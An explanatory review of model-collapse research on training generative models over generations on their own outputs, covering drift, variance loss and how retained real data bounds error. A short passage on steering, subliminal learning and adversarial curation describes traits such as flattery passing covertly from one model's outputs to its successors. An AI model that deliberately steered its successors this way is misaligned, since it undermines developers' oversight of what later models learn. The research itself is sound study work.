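# What model collapse experiments show about successive generations of AI models

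## What recursive training is and which versions have been tested

Recursive training means training a generative AI model, one that produces text, images or other data, on the output of an earlier generative model. The process becomes a loop when each new model's output helps train the next. Researchers have run such loops deliberately since about 2023, mainly to see how much of the original data's quality and variety survives. Their best-known finding is model collapse, in which the models progressively lose the original data's distribution over successive rounds. Some loops collapse within a few rounds and others stay stable, and much of the difference comes from how the experimenters set them up.

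### How a model learns a distribution and samples from it

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. For a die, the outcomes are its six faces. For English prose, they are all the passages someone might write, nearly all with probabilities close to zero. Nobody can write down the distribution for English prose, but a developer can collect examples from it. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a generative model is a distribution with adjustable parameters that approximates the unknown distribution behind the examples. Training changes the parameters until the examples become probable under the model.

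A large language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its probability for a whole passage is a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1 the program uses them as learned, and below 1 it exaggerates the differences among them. For example, two continuations with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. This change hardly matters in a single answer but matters a good deal if the answers become training data, because the rarer continuation is then much rarer in the next model's examples than it was in the first model's.

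### How outputs reach a later model

Much recursive training is unintentional. Developers train language models on text scraped from the web, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Image datasets also include AI-generated content. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found pictures from several older image generators in LAION-5B, a large dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

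Developers also produce synthetic data on purpose. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity family of language models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing selected web documents. Rephrased documents are hard to classify as either real data, which usually come from people, or synthetic data, which come from a model, because a model may have reworded facts that a person wrote down. Distillation links models more directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as transferring capability from a strong "teacher" model to a smaller "student", which can learn just by training on text the teacher generates.

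### One generation of the loop

A generation is one round of training a model and using it to produce data for the next model. Suppose an experimenter starts with 10,000 real encyclopedia passages. She trains a first model on them, generates 10,000 new passages with it, assembles the next training set by some rule, and trains a second model on that set. The second model then produces its own 10,000 passages. A chain of models trained this way is called a lineage.

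Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, write the assembly rule as a mixture. If pᵢ is the distribution behind the current dataset, p₀ the original distribution and q the model that has just finished training, the next dataset comes from

pᵢ₊₁ = α·q + β·pᵢ + γ·p₀

where α, β and γ are proportions that add up to 1. Their theorems take α = 1, so that every new example comes from the newest model. Their language experiments include a run that keeps a tenth of the original data.

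### The choices that separate the experiments

The setting with α = 1 is now commonly called "replace". Only the first generation trains on real data, and each later generation trains only on the previous one's synthetic data. Alemohammad and colleagues call nearly the same setting a "fully synthetic loop", and *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) calls it a "full synthetic data cycle". In the "accumulate" setting, each generation trains on the original real data plus all the synthetic data generated so far.

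Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, compared the replace and accumulate loops by fine-tuning language models, which means further training existing models. The replace loop used about 12,500 examples in every generation. The accumulate loop added that many each generation, so the tenth model trained on about 125,000. By then the real share, the fraction of the training data that is real, had dropped to a tenth, although the set still contained all the original examples.

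Accumulating data this way takes more computing power each round. Kazdan and colleagues therefore added a third design, accumulate and subsample, in which the dataset keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. A sample of 12,500 from the tenth generation's dataset would contain about 1,250 real examples, which is the same share as under accumulate but a tenth of the number. Any argument about how much real data a loop needs should therefore distinguish the share of real data from the number of real examples.

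The accumulate setup also gives later models more data overall, which might by itself explain a better result. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by letting an all-synthetic training set grow at the same rate. Performance still fell from one generation to the next, but more slowly.

All of these loops use one original stock of real data, but other designs add new real data every round. In Alemohammad and colleagues' fresh data loop, each generation draws from a corpus with a constant fraction of real data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the same arrangement for diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* describes an expanding version in which each generation adds a batch to all the earlier data. In the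 initial experiments, a tenth of each batch was new real data. New real data can restore rare cases that an intermediate model lost and, unlike the reused original sample, can also add cases that the sample missed.

Experiments also differ in where each model's training begins. Alemohammad and colleagues train every generation from scratch, as do Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Shumailov and colleagues start each round of fine-tuning from a pretrained model because training language models from scratch is so expensive. Training can also continue from the previous model's parameters. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested both loops that returned to the same initial model each round and loops that continued from the previous one. When every round restarts from the same model, only the synthetic dataset passes from one generation to the next.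 When training continues from the previous model, its parameters pass along too, so a tendency may persist because of the parameters, the text or both.

Finally, loops differ in whether they filter the outputs. In the simplest loops, every sample goes into the next training set. In others, a person, a ranking system or an automatic check keeps some samples and discards the rest.

### What the experimenters measure

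The measures below recur throughout the research. They can disagree about the same model.

| Measure | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | How poorly a model predicts real data that it did not train on. For text this is usually cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) | A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3; at 0.5 the loss is 0.69 |
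| Perplexity | The exponential of cross-entropy, readable as a number of equally likely options | A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of 10, the uncertainty of a fair choice among ten tokens |
| Variance | The spread of the outputs around their mean | If variance falls to a tenth of its first value, the outputs spread about a third as widely |
| Diversity | How much of the range of the real data the outputs cover. For images researchers often use recall, alongside precision for quality | A digit generator that draws only flawless sevens has high precision and very low recall |
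| Distance between distributions | How far the model's distribution lies from the real one. Wasserstein distance serves for simple distributions, Fréchet inception distance (FID) for images | Two bell curves of equal width with means 3 units apart have a Wasserstein-2 distance of 3 |

Perplexity needs care because researchers use it in two ways. They can score real text with a late model, where a rise means the model predicts that text less well. They can also score a late model's text with the first model, where a fall means that successive models are producing more of the text to which the first model already assigned high probability. Roe and colleagues note that a model stuck repeating itself can also get a low perplexity, since repetition is easy to predict. They added a version of the measure that uses only a short block of context.

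### Early collapse, late collapse and the three errors

Shumailov and colleagues divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the rare cases in the tail of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that "carries little resemblance to the original one", often with much less variance. The early stage is harder to notice. If rare cases make up 1 percent of the test data and the loss on them doubles from 4 to 8, the average loss rises by only 0.04.

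They trace the process to three sources of error that compound over generations. The main one, statistical approximation error, comes from finite samples. Some information can be lost each time a model's distribution is turned into a dataset, and the error vanishes only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the distribution. For example, a single bell curve cannot match data with two humps, however many examples it has. On its own, this error occurs only in the first generation, because the next bell curve can match the first one. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as the training objective or a bias in the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. More flexibility does not reliably help, since a flexible model can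 also reproduce the noise in its sample and pass it on to the next generation.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse, sometimes several in one paper. Three are based on population risk, the expected loss over the whole real distribution. Under these, collapse means that the risk rises catastrophically, rises at all above what real data alone would give, or grows without limit over successive generations. Four others concern the shape of the learned distribution: its variance shrinks toward zero, whole clusters of the data vanish or merge, its tail disappears, or the models start to produce things that the original distribution does not contain. Under the last definition, collapse means that synthetic data change the scaling laws, the regular way in which loss falls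 as training data grow.

One of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments shows how much hangs on the choice. They trained successive versions of StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces plus a growing pool of synthetic faces. By Schaeffer and colleagues' account, the FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse, because the images were further from the real ones than before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same curve and took it as evidence that accumulating data *avoids* collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Neither side had misread the figure. Under "any rise in population risk" the run collapsed, and under "growth without limit" it did not. (A plateau also fits awkwardly with Alemohammad and colleagues' own formal definition, which asks for an expected distance that grows with the generation.)

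The disagreement has continued since the survey. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) argues that definitions based on risk hide changes in a distribution's shape, and focuses on shrinking variance instead. A report that a loop "collapsed" is hard to use without knowing how collapse was measured, and a study that found no collapse may not have examined the distribution's tail.

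### Drift, directed shift, selection and steering

Loss of quality is only one way for a lineage to change, and a change in later models can have quite different causes.

Random drift is change from sampling error, with no preferred direction. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) describes it with a model from population genetics. If a word makes up 1 percent of the text, its expected share in the next generation is also 1 percent, but any actual batch will contain somewhat more or less. Repeating the process with new random draws would produce a different sequence of shares. Under replace, in a model that gives unseen words zero probability, a word that happens to receive no draws cannot return, so drift reduces variety.

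Directed shift is change in the same direction every generation, caused by the sampler, the learner or a selection rule. Alemohammad and colleagues include a sampling bias λ that multiplies the variance of a bell curve each time they sample from it. At λ = 1, the expected variance stays constant across generations. At λ = 0.8, it falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its initial value after ten generations. The learner can also shrink the variance. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of variance from ten samples is a tenth too low on average, and a training loop repeats that reduction every generation. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that this kind of estimator bias makes collapse worse.

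Selection means that a rule or a person decides which outputs enter the next training set. For example, people who use image generators often get several versions of a picture and post the one they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if the choices follow a fixed reward, a numerical score representing taste, retraining on the chosen outputs drives the expected reward to its maximum. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies loops in which some of the curation is hostile. In both cases, whoever chooses the outputs determines how the models change over generations.

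Steering, a narrower idea, means moving later models toward a particular target through the content of an earlier model's outputs. The target might be a trait, a measurable tendency such as flattery or a stated preference. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also describes steering a loop, but there the designers steer it by choosing outside reference data to mix in. Data poisoning, as Xie and Hu describe it, requires an attacker to craft the training examples.

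Subliminal learning, which Xie and Hu distinguish from collapse, is more relevant here. A teacher model that prefers owls generates data with no evident connection to owls, and a student trained on those data comes to prefer owls too, provided both started from the same reference model. This shows transmission over only one step. Xie and Hu suggest investigating whether a trait survives many such steps, and Roe and colleagues test this directly.

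To show that a later model's trait came from an earlier model's outputs, an experimenter has to vary only the earlier model and keep the learner, the starting parameters and the selection rule the same. Strategic steering also requires that the earlier model produced those outputs *because* of their effect on its successors. An experiment in which researchers plant the trait can establish that outputs pass it on, but the researchers chose the trait, not the earlier model.

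## Why rare cases and variance disappear when synthetic data replace real data

When each new model trains only on the previous model's output, sampling error alone can remove rare cases and, over enough generations, almost all variety. This can happen even if every model learns the frequencies in its training set exactly.

### Losing an item in one round

Suppose a model can produce many distinct items, such as words, and one of them has probability q. A single draw misses that item with probability 1 − q, so M independent draws all miss it with probability

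(1 − q)ᴹ

A dataset of 1,000 samples contains an item with a probability of 0.1 percent once on average, but the chance that it doesn't contain the item at all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the item is missing, a model that perfectly matches its training data gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. An item with a probability of 1 percent would be missing from only about one such dataset in 23,000.

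Any particular item is more likely to survive in a larger dataset, but a larger dataset also contains more words that occur only once. Riis points out that such a word has about a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the next round. This chance is nearly the same in a dataset of a thousand tokens as in one of a billion.

When many items are rare, losses begin almost immediately. If 100 items each have a probability of 0.1 percent, about 37 of them disappear in the first round of 1,000 samples. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) gives a formula for when the first loss will occur. Earlier formulas doubled in size with every item added, and the new one avoids this by treating each item's frequency as a separate random process. In a simple self-training test, collapse began at the time the formula predicted for the first loss.

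Riis also ran the loop on real prose, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. The starting texts were about 4 million words of Arthur Conan Doyle, 600,000 of Jane Austen and 356,000 of Charles Darwin. After 12 generations of full replacement, 47 percent of Doyle's distinct words remained, along with 45 percent of Austen's and 41 percent of Darwin's. Doyle's corpus was about eleven times the size of Darwin's but kept only a slightly larger share of its vocabulary.

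A smaller share of three-word sequences survived, between 16 and 21 percent. A sequence can disappear even if all its words remain, because the model also has to generate them in that order. When the preceding pair of words did not appear in its training text, the model uses a shorter context to choose the next word. The text therefore stays fluent but becomes more generic.

### Why one item is left at the end

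A perfect learner can lose items but never regain them, so the number of distinct items can only stay the same or fall. If all M examples happen to be the same item, the next model gives that item a probability of 1, every later dataset repeats it, and the loop has reached an absorbing state. While two or more items remain, there is always some chance that the next M draws all produce the same one, so given unlimited generations, the loop eventually reaches a single item.

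Shumailov and colleagues make this argument using a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. They extend it to models in general by noting that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model has a finite number of possible parameter settings. The extension applies only if the model can represent a distribution with a single output. The argument also does not show how long absorption takes, and they acknowledge that complete collapse may not occur within a few generations.

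The item that survives is a matter of chance, with odds that depend on its starting frequency. Suppose an item accounts for k of the M examples. The next model gives it probability k/M, so the expected number in the next dataset is M × k/M = k. The expected count is therefore k in every later generation too. At the end, the item either fills the whole dataset, with some probability P, or is gone. Its expected count at that point is P × M, which must still equal k, so

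P = k/M

An item that makes up 5 percent of the first dataset eventually becomes the only one left in 5 percent of lineages and disappears from the other 95 percent. Its average frequency across all lineages is still 5 percent, so the change is random drift rather than a directed shift.

Riis proves that P is still k/M when each round replaces only a fraction of the text and keeps the rest from the previous generation's dataset. When a quarter is replaced each round, drift takes a little over twice as long to reach the same outcome.

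The result depends on finite sampling. If each model supplied unlimited data, the perfect learner would copy any distribution of single items exactly, so every such distribution would be a fixed point. Models of word sequences can have slightly different absorbing states. Riis gives the example of a two-symbol model in which 0 always follows 1 and 1 always follows 0. It generates 010101… forever, and retraining on that text produces the same model.

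### The same process in genetics and language change

Population geneticists have studied this process, which they call genetic drift, for about a century. In their standard Wright-Fisher model, each generation is a random sample, drawn with replacement, of the one before it. There is no mutation, and no gene variant has an advantage. Riis proves that retraining on single-word frequencies follows exactly this model when synthetic data replace real data, with words as the gene variants. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the same parallel and interprets the loss of diversity in language models as "fixation", the geneticists' term for one variant taking over. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) linked learning to genetic drift well before the model collapse experiments. It describes chains in which each learner estimates a model from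 its teacher's samples and passes new samples to a student.

Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, applies the idea to human language. In the simplest version, a speaker remembers N occasions on which people expressed some meaning, copies one of them at random, and overwrites another with the copy. Every variant but one eventually disappears. Several variants can coexist if copying sometimes produces a different variant, the equivalent of mutation. The outcome also changes if speakers use a variant more or less often than it occurs in their memory. Blythe generally calls this selection, using the term more broadly than for filtering training data.

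Blythe proposes neutral evolution as a null model, which calculates what would happen if nothing favoured any variant. Ahern, Newberry and Clark (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, use it to test whether historical changes in language need any explanation beyond chance. They note that the strength of drift depends on how common a word is. For example, in a sample of 10,000 tokens, the count of a word with a frequency of 1 percent typically varies by about a tenth from one generation to the next, compared with about a hundredth for a word with a frequency of 50 percent. Rare words can therefore change proportionally faster than common ones even when nothing favours or disfavours them.

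The same test applies to lineages of AI models. Suppose 5 percent of a first model's answers contain flattery, and flattery behaves like a neutral item. Drift alone would eventually make flattery universal in 5 percent of lineages, so a single lineage where it took over would be weak evidence of steering. If it took over in 40 out of 100 lineages, drift would be a very poor explanation, though the cause could still be the learner or a filter rather than the earlier model.

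### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

Variance disappears in a similar way when the data are numbers on a continuous scale. Let each model be a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ². In every generation, an experimenter draws M numbers from the current curve and fits the next curve to them. To estimate the variance, she adds up the squared deviations from the sample mean and divides by M − 1. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give the resulting steps, which amount to

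μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + (σₜ/√M) × z

σ²ₜ₊₁ = σ²ₜ × χ²/(M − 1)

Here z is a draw from a standard bell curve, and χ² is a draw from the chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of M − 1. Each generation therefore multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so the expected variance stays the same.

In most lineages the variance shrinks anyway, because the factors multiply. A rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the starting value. With M = 100, the logarithm of the random factor averages about −0.0101. Over 100 generations the logarithms add up to about −1.01 on average, so the median variance is e⁻¹·⁰¹, or 0.36 of the original. About two-thirds of lineages end with between 0.09 and 1.5 times the original variance. A few end with much more, which keeps the average across lineages equal to the original variance.

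The mean also moves. The square of its change in each generation has an expected value of σ₀²/M, where σ₀² is the original variance. Changes in different generations are uncorrelated, so these expected squares add up. After 100 generations with M = 100, they total σ₀², so the mean has typically moved about one original standard deviation from where it started.

All of this happens with an unbiased estimator. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides by M, is biased downward, so it would also lower the expected variance to 0.37 of the original over the same 100 generations.

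Shumailov and colleagues prove that, with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 as the number of generations goes to infinity, while the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution grows without limit. This holds for any starting dataset with a sample variance above zero.

Suresh and colleagues show that the curve's mean settles at a finite value in every individual lineage, because its steps shrink along with the variance. Its expected distance from the original mean still grows forever, because that average over all lineages includes a dwindling minority in which the variance became very large and the mean wandered very far. A typical lineage ends as a narrow spike at some finite distance from the original mean, so the part of the theorem about unlimited distance is a poor guide to what one lineage will do.

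The theorem also depends on full replacement. The original article misprinted this assumption as α = γ = 0, which would mean that no new synthetic data entered the loop. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected it to β = γ = 0 in *Author Correction*.

The amount of error that accumulates also depends on whether the sample size stays fixed. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies loops in which the sample grows from one generation to the next. Suppose the variance is 1 and each round estimates only the mean, using n samples. Every round adds 1/n to the expected squared error, which reaches 100/n after 100 rounds. If the sample doubles every round, the additions are 1/n, 1/(2n), 1/(4n) and so on, and the total never exceeds 2/n. But ten doublings require 1,024 times the original amount of data.

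### The martingale argument and one outside data point

The discrete and Gaussian cases have the same cause. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi analyse it for exponential families in *Lost in Retraining* (2025; published in Physical Review Letters in 2026). Exponential families are a broad class of statistical models that includes bell curves, coin tosses and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. Fitting any of these models requires only a few averages from the data. For a coin, the share of heads is enough.

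Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. In these models, those parameters make the model's expected averages match the averages in the data. If 60 percent of the tosses were heads, the fitted coin has a 60 percent chance of heads, and the expected share in the next dataset is again 60 percent. Such a quantity is called a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its current value.

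A martingale that stays within fixed limits must eventually settle toward a single value. In this loop, it can settle only where sampling no longer changes it, which requires every example in the dataset to have the same value of the quantity being averaged. For coin flips, this means all heads or all tails.

Jangjoo and colleagues illustrate this with the Ising model, a set of units that each take the value +1 or −1. If the units are independent and 60 percent are +1 at the start, the loop ends with all units at +1 in 60 percent of runs. When the units influence one another, the loop can also stop at a mixture. With 20 units, for example, every output may end up with exactly ten at +1 and ten at −1. There are 184,756 such arrangements, and the model produces all of them equally often. An absorbing state can therefore retain much variety in features that the fitted averages do not measure.

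Their most striking result concerns data from outside the loop. In each generation they add m outside data points to the M synthetic ones, and they may also use a prior, a preference for some parameter values that enters the fitting. When M is large, the parameters θ eventually follow a stable distribution proportional to

p₀(θ)² × exp(−2m × D(θ))

where p₀ is the prior and D(θ) measures how far the model is from the source of the outside data. Without a prior, the first term drops out. With neither a prior nor outside data, no stable distribution exists and the loop collapses.

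M does not appear in the formula, so one outside point per generation can prevent absorption even among a million synthetic points, although one point in a million has almost no effect on an ordinary statistical estimate. The pull of the outside point and the variance that sampling error adds in each generation both shrink in proportion to 1/M, so they stay in balance however large the dataset becomes.

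The mathematical result requires outside data in every generation, and Jangjoo and colleagues write that the benefit depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data. In their Poisson example, the loop still ended at zero with a prior alone, but a small amount of outside data prevented this. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) described the result more broadly, announcing that one outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases".

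### What preventing absorption leaves open

A loop can avoid absorption and still produce a very inaccurate model. If each generation adds one real toss of a fair coin, the formula makes every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely in the long run. The model is then as likely to put heads at about 5 percent as at about 50 percent.

Rare cases do worse. For an item with a true probability of 1 percent and one real example per generation, the formula implies that the model gives the item a probability below 0.1 percent about nine-tenths of the time. The long-run average is still 1 percent because there are occasional periods when the item is far too common.

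Gilestro (2026) reaches a matching result from genetics in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measuring diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. When real examples are a small minority of the training set, including m of them in each generation maintains 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity, so one example maintains two-thirds and ten maintain 95 percent. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to limit the genetic isolation of a small population.

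This measure mostly reflects common items, though. An item of probability q needs about 1/q real examples per generation to have even a 63 percent chance of appearing among them. For a fact found in one document out of 10,000, that means about 10,000 real documents every time. (These figures are for fresh real data, and loops that accumulate the original data have different error bounds.)

Another drawback of a prior is that, if it is the only protection, the long-run formula contains p₀ but nothing from the original data. The models remain varied, but their variety comes from the prior, much as chains of Bayesian learners can converge to their prior expectations.

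### How many generations drift needs

Random drift is slow for common items. Gilestro gives the expected diversity after t generations, when synthetic data replace real data, as (1 − 1/M)ᵗ times its starting value, where M is the number of samples per round. With M = 1,000, diversity takes about 690 generations to halve. The bell curve has a similar time scale. Its typical variance falls to 1 percent of the original after about 4.6 × M generations, which is about 4.6 million generations with a million samples per round.

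Rare items disappear much sooner. Suresh and colleagues show that a word's lifetime is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original data. They prove that a word with k occurrences is still present after t generations with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−k × gₜ). The number gₜ starts at 1 and lies between 1/t and 3/t. For rare words in a large corpus this bound is close to the true probability, and it gives these figures:

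| Occurrences in the original data | Still present after 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The bound was also tested on models trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a million tokens per generation. It fitted well even for models that predict each word from several preceding ones, although the proof covers only single-word frequencies.

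In a corpus of a million tokens, about 84 percent of the words that occurred once would be gone after ten generations. In that time, overall diversity would fall by about 0.001 percent, and the share of a word that made up 10 percent of the text would typically change by only 0.1 percentage points.

The number of tokens can overstate M, however, because the calculation assumes independent draws. If 10,000 passages each discuss one topic, they provide only 10,000 draws of a topic, even if they contain several million tokens. Rare topics may therefore disappear faster than you would expect from the number of tokens.

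Neural networks also differ from the perfect learner. Gilestro compared several small networks with the drift calculation. Two kinds of sequence-generating network assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than predicted and kept producing spurious items. With such models, an item that disappears from the data may therefore return in a later generation. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Trained on handwritten digits and then on its own images, it went from thirty distinct types of image to one within fifteen generations, faster than drift would predict.

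These calculations apply even less directly to large modern networks. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that such networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. A team at King's College London reports similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, but has not yet tested larger ones. The time scale is still a useful check on experiments. If a common behaviour changes greatly within ten generations of training on large datasets, random drift is unlikely to be the main cause, and it is worth checking the sampler, the learner and any filter.

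## What the mathematics predicts when real data are kept or mixed in

One outside data point per generation can keep a loop from collapsing to a single output, but the models it produces may still be very inaccurate. To stay accurate, a loop has to keep more of the real data. Several groups have calculated how much error builds up when it does, and their answers depend heavily on whether the errors in the synthetic data are random or are all in the same direction.

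### Why the error levels off when data accumulate

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove their main result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples. It then predicts the number for each example from its inputs, and the next model learns from these predictions with random noise added.

The argument is easiest to follow for a model that estimates only a mean. Let mₙ be the estimate after n fits, and let σ² be the variance of the individual values. If the model after n − 1 fits generates T new values, their average is mₙ₋₁ + eₙ, where eₙ is sampling noise with variance σ²/T. Under replace, the next model adopts that average:

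mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + eₙ

As in the earlier bell-curve calculation, the variances of the noise terms add up, so the expected squared error after n fits is n times the first model's.

Under accumulate, the nth model averages n batches of equal size. The first n − 1 batches have an average of mₙ₋₁, because that is how the previous model got its estimate. Only the newest batch brings in new noise:

mₙ = [(n − 1) × mₙ₋₁ + mₙ₋₁ + eₙ] / n = mₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

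Dividing the noise by n divides its variance by n². The expected squared error is therefore

(σ²/T) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The typical error scales with the square root of this sum, so in later models it is at most about 28 percent larger than in the first.

A growing training set made only of synthetic data falls between these two. The nth model trains on n × T values from the latest model, so that round adds σ²/(nT) to the squared error. The total is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like the logarithm of n, very slowly but without limit.

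After 100 fits, replace gives a squared error 100 times the first model's, the growing synthetic set gives 5.2 times, and accumulate gives 1.63 times. Most of the improvement over replace therefore comes from having more examples. Keeping the old data reduces the error further and, unlike adding synthetic data, keeps it below a fixed limit.

The same multipliers apply to regression with d independent inputs of equal variance, where the first model's expected squared error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples per batch, the error starts at about 0.11σ² and never exceeds about 0.18σ² when data accumulate. Simulations by Gerstgrasser and colleagues matched these formulas almost perfectly.

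### Extending the bound to other models

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) shows that the factor of π²/6 extends beyond linear regression to a broad class of models based on exponential families, including logistic regression, which predicts the probabilities of categories. With large samples, the errors in all these loops follow the same sequence of bell-curve random variables, so the multipliers for replace and accumulate apply without a separate calculation for each model.

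They express the result as statistical efficiency, which measures how much real data would give the same accuracy. Suppose each batch holds 10,000 examples. After 100 generations under replace, the model is about as accurate as one trained on 100 real examples. Under accumulate, it is at least as accurate as one trained on about 6,100 real examples, however many generations pass. The same ratios apply to cross-entropy loss after subtracting the part that even a perfect model would have.

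Dey and Donoho note that most modern networks end in a layer of this kind, which turns internal features into probabilities. But their proof assumes that the inputs to that layer come from a fixed, known distribution. When developers retrain a whole network, the features change too, so the result doesn't directly cover large language models.

They also simulated a million lineages under accumulate-and-subsample for 100 generations, using the median as the estimator. The error seemed to level off above the accumulate limit, though they couldn't tell whether it had stopped growing. For a simple average with large samples, the calculation used above gives a ceiling of about 2.9 times the first model's squared error. This is higher than the accumulate limit because drawing the fixed-size sample adds noise.

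These bounds guarantee less for rare cases than they seem to. Accumulation keeps every original example, so an item in the real sample can't vanish from the training data, but its frequency can still drift. If a word occurred once among 1,000 original samples, its share starts at 0.1 percent and typically moves by about 0.08 percentage points over a long run of generations. A bound of 1.64 times the first model's error also helps little if that model estimated the rare frequency poorly.

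### What happens as the real share approaches zero

When data accumulate across generations, only 1/n of the training data is real at the nth fit. Dey and Donoho fix the number of generations and let the sample size go to infinity, so their result does not show how many samples a very long loop needs.

Barzilai and Shamir, in *When Models Don’t Collapse*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, address this for models that generate complete examples. Every generation fits all the data so far by maximum likelihood. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the distance between the parameters after T generations and the true parameters is at most

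C × √(log(4d/δ) / n)

where n is now the number of samples per generation, d is the number of parameters, and C is a constant that depends on the model family. T doesn't appear in the bound, so the error stays under control even as the real share approaches zero. The number of samples per generation does have to increase with T, but only about as fast as the fourth power of its logarithm. Going from 100 generations to 10,000 raises the requirement by less than a factor of 16.

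The core of the proof resembles the calculation for the mean. The newest batch is one of t + 1, so its noise moves the parameters roughly 1/(t + 1) as much as it would if that batch were used alone. This noise averages zero given everything that came before, so the squared movements add up to a finite total, which again involves π²/6. The rest of the proof shows that the remaining corrections stay small as long as all the earlier models were close to the truth.

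The theorem assumes that the model family contains the real distribution, that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, and that the data are informative enough to determine those parameters. Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. This is harder to accept for the last condition, because many different parameter settings of a large network can give nearly the same outputs. The theorem's constants also depend on the architecture, so a developer can't use the theorem alone to work out how many samples a particular network would need.

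They also show that accumulation can fail badly without such assumptions. In their first counterexample, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter that trims a little off the top of this range and moves the lost probability to between 2 and 3. Part of the moved probability forms a spike that becomes extremely narrow as the parameter grows.

The first fit is almost perfect because the largest of n real samples falls only about 1/n short of 1. The model therefore puts very little probability between 2 and 3. But it also generates n samples, and for any n there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one lands there. If one does, a large value of the parameter places a very narrow spike on that sample, which makes its likelihood extremely high. Maximum likelihood fitting then yields that value even though all the real data are still in the training set, and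 the second model ends up far from the real distribution.

This example uses a different model family for each sample size. A more elaborate example uses a single family, and the number of generations before collapse can grow extremely slowly with the sample size n, for example as log log n.

Barzilai and Shamir conclude that accumulation doesn't always protect models, even those that learn well from real data alone. They acknowledge that their examples are artificial and doubt that such a failure could occur without abrupt changes like the spike. The counterexamples are a good reason to state the assumptions under which accumulation works, but they are weak evidence that ordinary neural networks would fail in this way.

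### Keeping a constant share of real data

A loop can instead include the same share of real data in every generation. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) study such a loop in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. Each new model starts from the previous model's parameters and trains on the original real data plus samples from that previous model, with λ synthetic examples for each real one.

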